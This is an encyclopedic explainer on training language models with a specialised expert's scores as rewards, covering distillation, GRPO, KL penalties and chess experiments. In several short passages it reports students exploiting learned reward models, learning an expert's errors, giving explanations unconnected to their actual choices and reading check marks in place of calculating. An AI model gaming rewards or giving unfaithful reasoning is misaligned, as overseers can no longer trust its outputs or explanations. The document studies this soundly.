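# Training a general language model on the scores of a specialised expert model

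## What does it mean to train a language model on an expert's scores?

Training a language model on an expert's scores is a machine-learning method in which a specialised program, the expert, grades the answers of a general language model, the student. An algorithm then adjusts the student so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The expert may be a chess engine, a model that predicts how cells react when a gene is switched off, or a metric that rates translations. It usually has one narrow skill and cannot hold a conversation, while the student can converse about almost anything but starts out weak at the expert's task. The method combines the older techniques of knowledge distillation, which copies the behaviour of one neural network into another, and reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and reward.

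### Language models and how they are trained

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. To produce an answer, a computer draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for selecting actions. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs, given an input. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the situation as the prompt plus the text so far, and each action as the choice of one more token.

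Pre-training, the first stage, adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of each next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same training on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with an answer for the model to imitate. Someone has to supply these answers beforehand. For chess, each prompt could be a position and its answer the best move.

Reinforcement learning does not require example answers for the student to imitate. The student produces a complete output, called a rollout, and some procedure assigns it a number, called the reward. The algorithm then changes the student's parameters to make rollouts with higher rewards more probable. Typically, only the finished answer receives a reward, so individual tokens are not scored separately. The reward can come from any procedure that turns a finished answer into a number, including one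 that could not have written the answer.

### Distillation and its need for a shared output

The term "knowledge distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. A large network, or the average of many networks, classifies images more accurately than a small one but takes too much computation to run for large numbers of users. Such a classifier gives a probability to every category, but ordinary training uses only the correct category. Hinton and his co-authors pointed out that the probabilities of the wrong categories also carry information. A classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of showing a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it gives to a carrot, and the ratio reflects what the network has learned about which things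 look alike. So they trained the small network to reproduce all of the large network's probabilities, which they called soft targets.

The mechanics are short. The network computes a raw number zᵢ for each category i and converts these into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the "temperature", normally 1. A higher T flattens the list, making the very small probabilities large enough to influence training. Training then adjusts the small network to minimise −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, where p is the large network's flattened list and q is the small network's.

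On a test set of handwritten digits, a large, carefully regularised network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the plain way, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the examples used for the transfer. The small network still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set once they had corrected a single parameter, its bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

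The formula sums over categories i, so category i has to mean the same thing for both networks. Two digit recognisers meet this condition because they share the same ten categories. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to Atari video games. The network to be copied was an action-value network, written Q(s, a), which estimates how good each possible action a is in a situation s. The copy chose among the same joystick actions, so the outputs still matched, although the values were expected future points and first had to be turned into probabilities. Rusu and colleagues compared three training targets. On the game Breakout, a copy trained only on the best action reached 78% of the original's score, a copy trained to reproduce the raw values reached 34%, and a copy trained on the full set of probabilities reached 95%. The full set also came first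 on the other three games they compared. To train one network to play ten games with different sets of actions, they had to give it a separate output layer for each game.

Even two language models can fail the condition, because each cuts text into tokens differently. If one vocabulary has "120" as a single token and another has to write it as 1, 2, 0, there is no common list of tokens over which to compare probabilities. In April 2026, Singh, Wu and colleagues called distillation between models with different tokenizers "a largely unsolved problem" in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*. Since then, Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) have made progress in *CSD* by grouping both models' tokens into stretches of identical text and matching the probabilities of those stretches. This raised an eight-billion-parameter student's average accuracy by up to 4.2 points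 over the best rival method they tested.

A chess engine's output is much less like the student's than a second language model's would be. The engine gives a value for a position, or for each legal move. The student gives a probability for each of many thousands of tokens, computed afresh at every step, and it may write several paragraphs of analysis before it names a move. A trainer could turn the engine's values into probabilities over moves and compare them with the student's at the point where it names its move, but the words before that point would have no target because the engine scores only positions and moves.

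Scoring the finished answer removes the difficulty. The student writes its analysis and ends with a move in a fixed format, a few lines of code extract the move, and the expert evaluates it. The two systems need to share only a notation for moves. In the chess paper *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a move with an estimated 67% chance of winning earns a reward of 0.67. Hwang and colleagues describe this as a form of knowledge distillation, which fits its purpose but stretches the term's original meaning. Hinton's small network received the whole list of probabilities for every example, whereas the chess student receives one number for each move it tries and has to work out the expert's ranking over many trials.

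### One position and four moves

Take a chess position with four candidate moves, to which the expert assigns winning chances of 0.92, 0.67, 0.65 and 0.30.

| Move | Best-move label | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the answer | 1 | 0.92 |
| B | none | 0 | 0.67 |
| C | none | 0 | 0.65 |
| D | none | 0 | 0.30 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the label raises the probability of A. Since probabilities add up to one, the others fall, and nothing in the label makes B fall less than D, although B keeps a good position and D probably loses. A binary reward, which papers call sparse, gives 1 for the one accepted answer and 0 for any other, so it doesn't distinguish B from D either. A graded reward, which papers call dense, gives different credit to better and worse answers, so a student that has not yet found A can still learn that B beats D. The student can also learn that the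 choice between B and C hardly matters, which a single label cannot show. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) prepared a large chess dataset for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, and when two moves tied for best, they had to pick one arbitrarily as the label. A network trained on such labels is corrected for playing the other.

Their dataset of ten million games contained about 530 million distinct positions, each with one best-move label. Scoring every legal move in those positions produced 15.3 billion values, or roughly 29 for each label.

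Coverage matters at least as much. A label exists only for a position that someone has annotated, and it covers only the recorded answer. The expert can also score the unrecorded moves, many of them bad, that a student model produces during training. There are also too many chess positions for any collection to cover. When Ruoss and colleagues drew test games from a different month, about 85% of the positions were absent from their enormous training set.

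The 0.92 is still only an estimate for the position, and its reliability depends on what produced it.

### What kinds of program serve as experts?

Search programs are the strongest experts in board games. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, explores sequences of future moves and evaluates the positions at the end of them. It reports an advantage c in hundredths of a pawn, which a standard formula, 100/(1 + exp(−0.00368208·c)), converts into a winning percentage. Being one pawn ahead comes to about 59%. KataGo does similar work for Go. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to obtain the ten most promising moves for each position, with their likely continuations and win rates. A search program's estimates improve with computing time, and their quality also depends on how that time is divided. In a tournament run by Ruoss and his co-authors, Stockfish had a rating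 of 2711 with 50 milliseconds for each legal move, and 2935 with 1.5 seconds of search on the whole position, which is roughly the same total time.

An action-value network scores a move without searching ahead. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues has 270 million parameters and learned to predict Stockfish's values from those 15.3 billion examples. It solves 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, but its tournament rating was 2299, about 400 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. Hwang and his co-authors used this network as their expert, so their language model learned from an approximation of Stockfish's estimates.

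Some experts are predictors fitted to experimental results. In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues trained a student on questions such as whether suppressing the gene AARS in a certain line of liver cells is likely to change the activity of the gene ATAD2B. One of their experts was a small neural network fitted to laboratory results from three cell lines. It then predicted results for a fourth. They call such an expert a soft verifier, which returns an estimated probability that an answer is right instead of a laboratory measurement.

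Learned quality metrics do the same job for translation. In *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, the Google Translate Research Team (2026) used MetricX, which takes a source text and its translation and returns a number from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). The team reversed this scale for training so that higher is better. A second metric, AutoMQM, marks the stretches of text that contain errors. Training can then apply the reward to the faulty words, which gives the model more detailed feedback than the single number per answer that a chess student gets.

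Exact checkers differ from expert models because they don't estimate anything. A proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, and a unit test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model trained with rewards for mathematical answers that matched the known solution and programs that passed a set of test cases. A test suite may be incomplete, but it will not pass a program that fails one of its tests, however the model is trained. Such checks exist only where someone can write down exact rules or already has the answer.

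Reward models fitted to human preferences estimate approval. They learn from pairs of answers, one marked as preferred, to score the preferred kind higher. A chess engine, by contrast, estimates who will win, and a cell model estimates what an experiment would show, so their estimates could in principle be checked against real outcomes. Guo and colleagues didn't use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found that students learn to exploit them in large-scale training. In their last stage of reinforcement learning, they used preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Most of the experts described here are also neural networks, so the same concern may apply when their scores are used as rewards.

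These categories overlap. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, its result for that position is close to a proof. Translation metrics are closer to preference models because they too are fitted to human judgements. *QE-EBM* (2024) describes the widely used COMET estimators as trained on pairs of texts with human ratings. AutoMQM learned from ratings in which professional translators mark each error and its severity under a fixed scheme. This method is more systematic than asking which of two answers someone prefers, but the ratings are still opinions.

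### Why train this way?

Researchers usually train a language model on an expert model's scores because other labels are scarce. Go has millions of recorded games but little written reasoning about them. Ma and colleagues could use KataGo to annotate 10 million positions, but their collection of human commentary had only 100,000 cases. In biology, each label comes from a slow and expensive experiment, which more computers would not speed up.

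Querying an expert, by contrast, takes a fraction of a second, and the trainer can do it for anything the student produces. But the time adds up: at 50 milliseconds each, the 15.3 billion chess evaluations took about 8,864 days of computing time, spread over many machines. An action-value network is one way to do that computation once and reuse the result.

Training on an expert's scores is also meant to combine sound judgement and explanation in one system. Chess engines play far better than people but don't explain their moves in readable terms, while language models explain moves fluently but often misjudge them or propose illegal ones. Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Reasoning with cells*, a general-audience account of the biology project, makes the same case for its field, where the underlying cell model takes and returns complex data that only specialists can handle, and the student lets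 a biologist ask questions in plain English.

Narrow training can weaken the student's general abilities. Hwang and colleagues mention the risk that heavy training on chess notation reduces a model's replies to fragments of notation. To guard against this kind of loss, Google's translation team made 30% of its fine-tuning data general instructions and added a general-purpose reward model to the translation metrics. The Go researchers mixed in reasoning about mathematics and code.

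The value of the method depends on two things that remain uncertain. The first is what the student learns from the expert. Hinton and his co-authors proposed thinking of a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and on that view a student that gives the expert's answers has the expert's knowledge. But this student also gives reasons for its moves, and the expert scored only the moves. The student could learn which moves score well while giving explanations that have little to do with how it chose them.

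Training on an expert's scores can also train the student towards the expert's mistakes, because the algorithm raises the score whether or not the score is correct. Information the expert lacks can cause the same problem. The chess network of Ruoss et al. takes in the current position with almost none of the game's history, and a chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times. In a winning position, the network can therefore give a high score to a move that repeats the position a third time and allows a draw.

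## How does a score change the student?

The chess and Go experiments both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The student answers the same question several times, the expert scores each answer, and the algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares each answer's score with one predicted by a second network, usually about as large as the student. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. Yang and colleagues found in their survey that methods without such a network dominate current practice.

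### One step of training

In the chess position from the previous section, the expert scores moves A, B, C and D at 0.92, 0.67, 0.65 and 0.30. Suppose that before training, the student plays them 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% of the time, respectively.

The trainer samples a group of rollouts for this position, each containing some analysis and a final move. Hwang and colleagues sampled eight for each chess position and Shao and colleagues sampled 64 for each mathematics question, but this example uses four. Suppose the student plays B, C, C and D. A short program extracts the moves, and the expert scores them 0.67, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.30. Hwang and colleagues also added 0.1 for a correctly formatted reply and 0.1 for writing in English. If all four rollouts earn both bonuses, every reward rises by 0.2 and the result of the next calculation doesn't change.

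That calculation turns each reward rᵢ into an "advantage", which measures how much better the rollout did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here the mean is 0.5675 and the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the rewards, is about 0.155.

| Move in rollout | Graded reward | Graded advantage | Binary reward | Binary advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
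| C | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.30 | −1.73 | 0 | 0 |

The student never tried A, so the group teaches nothing under a binary reward. The graded reward still separates D from the other moves.

Uninformative groups are common with binary rewards. If the student finds the accepted answer with probability p, all G rollouts in a group get the same reward, and so give no update, with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to the success rates of an eight-billion-parameter model on 215,608 mathematics problems. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no update. In the chess example, 66% of groups of eight would give no update with a binary reward, compared with about 0.4% with the graded reward.

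To change the student, the trainer needs the direction in which to move its parameters so that the expected reward rises. Write π(y) for the probability that the student produces rollout y, and ∇ for the direction of steepest increase. The expected reward is Σ π(y) r(y), and only π depends on the parameters. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), it follows that

∇ (expected reward) = average over rollouts of r(y) ∇log π(y)

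For each sampled rollout, the trainer computes the change to the student's weights that would make the rollout more probable, multiplies it by the rollout's reward, and averages the results. The expert supplies only the reward, r(y). Subtracting the average reward from each rollout's reward makes the estimate less noisy and leaves its expected direction essentially unchanged.

A simplified student picks its move in a single draw and has one adjustable raw number per move. Training on the group above raises C's number by 0.27 and B's by 0.17, lowers D's by 0.43 and leaves A's unchanged. With a step size of 1, far larger than a real one, D's probability falls from 50% to 34%, while C's rises from 30% to 42% and B's from 15% to 19%. C gains more than B, despite scoring lower, because the student happened to sample C twice. A's probability also rises slightly, from 5.0% to 5.3%, because the probability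 that D loses is spread across the other moves.

A real student reaches its move through hundreds of tokens. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same advantage applies to every token, including those of the analysis. A sensible remark in the rollout that ended in D becomes less likely along with the move. The original algorithm also divides each rollout's update by its length, so a bad move after 1,000 tokens of analysis gets a tenth of the penalty per token that it would get after 100. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this encourages long wrong answers. Removing this division and the division by the standard deviation made incorrect answers much shorter in the paper's experiments.

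Two safeguards limit the change. One is clipping, which matters when the trainer makes several updates from the same batch of rollouts. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the student sampled it. GRPO raises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A)

where "clip" holds ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. With ε = 0.2, the value in the chess experiment, a token in a good rollout that started at 10% gets no further push once it reaches 12%, and a token in a bad rollout gets none once it falls to 8%. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, as Shao and colleagues did, ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect.

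The other safeguard is the KL penalty, which discourages the student from moving far from a reference policy, π_ref, usually the student as it was before reinforcement learning. For each token, GRPO computes π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1. This is zero if the token's probability has not changed, 0.19 if it has doubled and 0.31 if it has halved. GRPO multiplies the result by a weight β and subtracts it from the objective. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04, and Hwang and colleagues to only 0.001.

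Researchers who use exact checkers often drop the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that a checker stays accurate however far the student moves from its starting model, whereas a learned reward model is reliable only on outputs similar to those it was trained on. There is therefore more reason to keep the penalty when the expert is a learned model.

### In what sense is this distillation?

The link to distillation comes from the KL penalty. For a given question, write the objective as

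J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π_ref), a measure of how far π is from π_ref. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Now define a target policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. After substituting this into J, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

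J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, so raising the objective is the same as bringing the student closer to π*, and the best possible student is π* itself. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats this as updating a belief, with the starting policy as the prior and the scores as the evidence. The expert's scores and the student's starting policy together define π*, although the expert never outputs it.

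The table below gives the target for the chess position with β = 0.1. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a student that almost never plays A, with the probability taken from A added to D.

| Move | Score | exp(score/β) | Start | Target | Start, A rare | Target, A rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.30 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.5499 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.65 | 665 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
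| B | 0.67 | 812 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| A | 0.92 | 9,897 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |

In the first case the average score rises from 0.49 to 0.81. Always playing A would raise it to 0.92, but the KL penalty for such a large change would be 0.30, leaving 0.62. The target policy has a smaller penalty, which leaves 0.67. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output.

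If the student began with equal probabilities for all four moves, π* would be exp(r/β) divided by the sum of exp(r/β) over the four moves. Hinton and colleagues used this formula for soft targets, with the scores as raw numbers and β as the temperature. In ordinary training, the target also depends on the student's starting probabilities, so C ends up more likely than B in the table although the expert scores B higher.

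Training on scores also compares the student with its target in the opposite direction from ordinary distillation. Hinton's loss averages over the large network's probabilities, so it heavily penalises a small network for leaving out something the large one makes likely. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), averages over the student's own outputs, so it heavily penalises outputs that the target makes improbable but penalises omissions much less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) draws the same contrast and puts distillation and imitation closer to the forward direction. A student trained on scores can therefore do fairly well on the reverse KL while missing good moves that it never tries.

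The expert scores only the move, not the student's explanation of it, so two rollouts that end in the same move get the same factor exp(r/β) and have the same relative probabilities in π* as in π_ref. Lines of analysis that tend to lead to good moves become more common, but among the rollouts that end in move A, the target contains the same mixture of sound reasoning and nonsense as before training.

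### When the student rarely tries the best move

In the last column of the table, A's probability has risen thirtyfold and is still only 0.3%. In practice a student may not get even that far, because the update works from sampled rollouts. The chance that a group of eight contains a move with probability p is

1 − (1−p)^8

If the student has a 5% chance of choosing a move in a single rollout, a group of eight rollouts has a 34% chance of including that move. If the chance per rollout is 0.01%, only 0.08% of groups will include it, or about one in 1,250, and the trainer would need roughly 6,900 rollouts for an even chance of seeing the move at least once. Hwang and colleagues trained once on each of 19,200 positions, with eight rollouts per position.

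The weaker KL penalty of β = 0.001 would not solve this problem. It raises A's advantage over B in the exponent to 250, so the target policy puts nearly all its probability on A even if the student initially gives A a probability of 0.0001. The mathematical optimum then depends almost entirely on the expert, but the student gets no training signal from A's high score unless it samples A. It can still improve indirectly, because all positions share the same parameters. An update from a position where it did sample a strong move may make a similar move more likely here.

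### What the mean and the spread remove

GRPO trains on advantages instead of scores, so its target is not exactly π*. Subtracting the mean removes all information about how good the position is. A group scoring 0.97, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60 has the same advantages as the worked example, and so does one scoring 0.37, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.00. The first group comes from a nearly won position and the second from a poor one, but the student gets the same update. From this update it learns which moves are better than its usual ones, but not who is winning.

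Dividing by the spread removes the size of the differences. Suppose the four rollouts had scored 0.67, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.65. Their advantages would be 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, the same as for one right answer and three wrong ones under binary scoring. A gap of two percentage points, perhaps smaller than the expert's error, would count as much as the difference between winning and losing. With two rollouts, the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the scores are tied.

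Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, showed that for a question with two possible answers and very large groups, GRPO settles on a policy that gives the better answer a probability of at least 1/(1+β²), whatever the gap between the scores. At β = 0.04, that minimum is 99.8%. Under the exponential formula, a student that started at 50–50 would give an answer scoring two points higher a probability of only 62%. They also showed that dividing by the spread has the same effect as multiplying the KL weight by the spread, so the penalty weakens when the answers' scores hardly differ.

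They also found that GRPO's KL term pushes the student as if the two policies in the divergence were swapped. The exponential form returns only if the trainer corrects this term and stops dividing by the spread. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested different ways of adding the penalty while training two models on mathematics. GRPO's version trained stably, but students did better in both mathematics and other subjects when the penalty was part of the reward and pushed them in the correct direction on average.

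The spread matters more for expert scores than for right-or-wrong marks, because graded scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows mathematically that dividing by the spread amplifies noise most on questions where rewards hardly vary. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation system whose reward depended on how many people had named an item. A hit on an item that only one of 40 people had named could get the same advantage as a hit on an item that all 40 had named. One training run with these rewards diverged after about 850 steps, but another, which also controlled the length of the lists, trained normally. The paper therefore treats the problem as a worst case, not the typical result.

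Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division. The evidence for it is mixed. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several variants on school mathematics with a model of about one billion parameters, and final accuracy ranged only from 49.7% to 53.7%. In *GDPO* (2026), where students learned to call software tools and earned separate rewards for correctness and format, 0% of replies were correctly formatted without the division, against 76% with standard GRPO. Chess students also earn a format reward alongside the expert's score, so a trainer who drops the division should check that they still learn the format. Another option is to divide by the spread of the whole batch, so that a decisive position still influences the student more than a trivial one.

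It is unclear how much the lost information matters in chess. When Hwang and colleagues replaced each move's winning chance with its rank among the legal moves, both students they tested ended up at about the same level as with the original scores. Perhaps a chess student can use little beyond the order of the moves. But GRPO had already removed much of the information about size from the original scores, so the comparison is inconclusive.

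### Choosing the likelier answer and knowing how likely it is

A student rewarded with probabilities does not learn to report them. Suppose an expert in biology gives a 70% chance that switching off one gene affects another, and the student must answer yes or no. A "yes" earns 0.7 and a "no" earns 0.3. If the student says yes with probability q, its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1−q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

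which is highest at q = 1. The student learns to say yes every time, and it would learn the same if the expert's estimate were 51% or 99%. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 stops a student that started at 50–50 from going all the way, but it still ends at about 98%, not 70%.

To learn probabilities, the student has to state them and be rewarded for their accuracy. A common reward is the logarithmic score, which gives a student that states p̂ a reward of log p̂ if the answer is yes and log(1−p̂) if it is no. If the true probability is p, the expected reward is p log p̂ + (1−p) log(1−p̂), and setting its derivative to zero gives the maximum at p̂ = p. Ma and colleagues used a related idea in Go, basing part of the reward on how accurately the student estimates the win rate of its move.

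*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested the logarithmic score on data from a real gene-disruption experiment. A four-billion-parameter student read about a disrupted gene and a cell trait, then gave the chance, from 1% to 99%, that the disruption strongly affected the trait. Its reward was the logarithmic score of that estimate against the laboratory result. With standard GRPO, the estimates were off by 29 percentage points on average. Without GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards, the error was about 4 points. Accuracy hardly changed, at 67% and 68%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

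A small example shows why dividing by the spread causes overconfidence. Suppose the true chance is 80% and three rollouts give estimates of 80%, 90% and 99%. Their rewards are −0.22, −0.11 and −0.01 if the answer is yes, and −1.61, −2.30 and −4.61 if it is no. The division magnifies the small differences in the first case and shrinks the large ones in the second, which removes most of the extra penalty for a confident mistake. Averaged over both outcomes, the rollout that gave 99% gets an advantage of 0.67 and the one that gave the correct 80% gets −0.82. Without the division, the averages are −0.27 and 0.16, which favours the correct estimate.

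An expert that supplies the probability itself can avoid this problem. The trainer can put the expert's 80% directly into the formula for the expected reward instead of waiting for a random outcome. Dividing by the spread then cannot change which statement in the group scores highest. But the student would be learning to match the expert's estimate. As Bereket and Leskovec note, this approach depends on having reliable probabilities in advance.

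### Using the scores offline

GRPO needs the expert throughout training because the current student generates each group of rollouts. If the expert is slow, a trainer can instead collect a large set of rollouts from the starting student, score them once and train on the stored results.

The simplest version, rejection sampling fine-tuning, trains the student to imitate only the best-scored rollouts. From the group B, C, C, D, it would keep B and treat it as a labelled answer, so the student would learn nothing about the difference between C and D. Keeping every rollout and weighting each in proportion to exp(r/β) retains more of the expert's information. With β = 0.1, the four rollouts get weights of 0.38, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.01. With enough samples, this trains the student towards the same π* as before, but by minimising KL(π*‖π), the direction used in ordinary distillation.

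Another option is to turn the scores into preference pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes as recasting alignment as a classification problem. The group gives five pairs: B beats C twice, B beats D once and C beats D twice. For each winner w and loser l, training minimises

−log σ(β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)])

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The method relies on the same equation as the distillation argument. Each reward equals β log[π*/π_ref] plus a constant, and the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. No sampling is necessary during training.

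But a pair records only which answer scored higher. At β = 0.1, the ratio of B's probability to D's must grow by a factor of about 40 to match the target policy, and the ratio of B's to C's by only 1.22. DPO at first pushes the answers in both pairs apart equally hard, and it keeps pushing B and C apart after they have reached the right ratio. GRPO with two rollouts loses the same information. Leaving out pairs with nearly equal scores would reduce the error.

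Stored rollouts also go out of date. Shao and colleagues trained a student with 1.3 billion parameters to imitate correct answers, sampled either from the starting student or from the current one, and tested it on two mathematics benchmarks. The two methods did about equally well early on, when their samples were still similar, but sampling from the current student gave clearly better results later. Imitating only the better answers may reduce accuracy less than using old ones. One variant in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* sampled from the current student and reinforced only the above-average rollouts, and its accuracy was within about four percentage points of the others.

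## Do graded scores teach chess better than right-or-wrong rewards?

Hwang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, training three language models on chess puzzles with graded and with binary rewards. The graded reward generally worked better, and two of the three models learned nothing from the binary one. But all the models levelled off at 25–30% of the test puzzles or lower, and in later studies binary rewards clearly improved models that had already been taught some chess.

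### How strong is the expert?

The expert was Ruoss and colleagues' action-value network, which learned to predict 15.3 billion of Stockfish's scores. They divided the possible winning chances, from 0% to 100%, into 128 equal intervals. For each move, the network assigns a probability to every interval, and the average of the intervals, weighted by those probabilities, is the move's estimated winning chance. To play, a program queries the network about every legal move and picks the one with the highest estimate.

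The network scored 95.4% on puzzles from the chess website Lichess. A puzzle counts as solved only if the network finds every move of the solution. Stockfish solves 99.8% with 50 milliseconds per legal move.

The network's Elo rating, an estimate of playing strength based on results against rated opponents, is harder to determine. In fast games on Lichess it reached 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 2895 would score about 97% against one rated 2299. The network's tournament rating of 2299 doesn't confirm the lower figure, because Ruoss and colleagues set the tournament scale to make the two match.

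They suggest three reasons for the gap. Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable. People tend to resign lost positions, but programs play on, and the network sometimes fails to finish off a won game. Finally, a chess master who looked at its games noticed occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more often than people do.

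The network's accuracy on the students' training positions matters more than its rating when it serves as the expert. Those positions came from puzzles of a kind the network nearly always solves, so its mistakes about the best move cannot explain why the students stopped at 30%. It may be less accurate at ordering the weaker moves. A version with nine million parameters had a rank correlation with Stockfish of only about 0.26, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If no moves tie, that means it ordered about 63% of pairs of moves correctly. The full-sized network is presumably better, but some of the differences in a graded reward will still be noise.

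In ordinary supervised training, Ruoss and colleagues found that a small network that learned the value of every move solved 83.3% of puzzles, against 65.7% for one that learned only Stockfish's best move. Most of this advantage seems to come from having more values to learn from, and an experiment with equal numbers of examples largely confirmed this. Reinforcement learning doesn't offer the same advantage, because each rollout gets one number under either kind of reward. Any benefit from a graded reward has to come from separating rollouts that a binary reward would score the same.

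### The experiment and its results

Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, from Alibaba, and Llama3.1-8B, from Meta. The last number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. They took Lichess puzzles with difficulty ratings from 200 to 2800 and split the solutions into 19,200 positions, each with one accepted move. The prompt gave the position in FEN, a one-line notation that records where every piece stands, along with all the legal moves and a brief explanation of how each piece moves. The model had to write an analysis and then an answer.

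Training lasted 150 steps, or one pass through the positions with eight rollouts for each, and took about 14 hours on four GPUs. Hwang and colleagues trained each student twice from the same starting point, once with each reward. They trained a third version using supervised fine-tuning on the accepted moves, without any written analysis.

They tested the students on the same 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues had used, and again counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. This is strict, because a student that finds each move with a probability of 52% will solve only 27% of the puzzles where it must find two moves.

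The graded reward generally beat both the binary reward and supervised fine-tuning. The binary reward failed completely with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B, so Qwen2.5-7B is the only model on which two working rewards can be compared. Hwang and colleagues take the graded reward's advantage over supervised fine-tuning as evidence that reasoning helps. But the supervised version lacked both the written analysis and the expert's scores, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

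Both students that failed after binary training wrote incoherent text in their published samples. Llama3.1-8B wrote hundreds of unrelated words, then gave another long string of them as its answer. Qwen2.5-3B's sample was shorter and contained no final move. After training with the graded reward, both students answered in the right format with a legal move, although Llama's analysis still made little sense.

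One possible cause is the entropy bonus, a small term rewarding randomness that Hwang and colleagues included in the training objective. When all eight rollouts earn the same reward, only this bonus and the KL penalty still act on the student, and the bonus may have pushed it towards random text. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a binary reward with other settings might have left these students no better at chess but still able to write.

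For comparison, Hwang and colleagues put human experts at 60–80% on such puzzles and cite a score of 66.5% for models with an Elo rating of 1800. Ruoss and colleagues report the 66.5% score for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model rated 1755 against programs. The students therefore scored far below another general language model, although that model had the advantage of seeing the full record of moves in each game.

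### How much did the prompt help?

Without the list of legal moves, the students learned nothing useful. They could not reliably work out which moves were legal, and the list reduces the task to choosing among about 30 moves.

Students also learned much less when moves were written in UCI notation, which gives the starting and final squares (g6g7), than in standard algebraic notation, which names the piece and its destination (Qg7 for a queen move to g7). Hwang and colleagues suspect that this is because pre-training text contains more algebraic notation.

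But algebraic notation also adds a plus sign to every check and a hash sign to every checkmate. In one published example, the list of legal moves includes "Qg7#", which is checkmate. The student calls this move "direct but risky" and then plays it. A student could learn to prefer marked moves without calculating anything, and this would often work in tactical puzzles. Some of the 25–30% may therefore come from reading these marks. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, used the same prompt template but switched to UCI notation to remove them.

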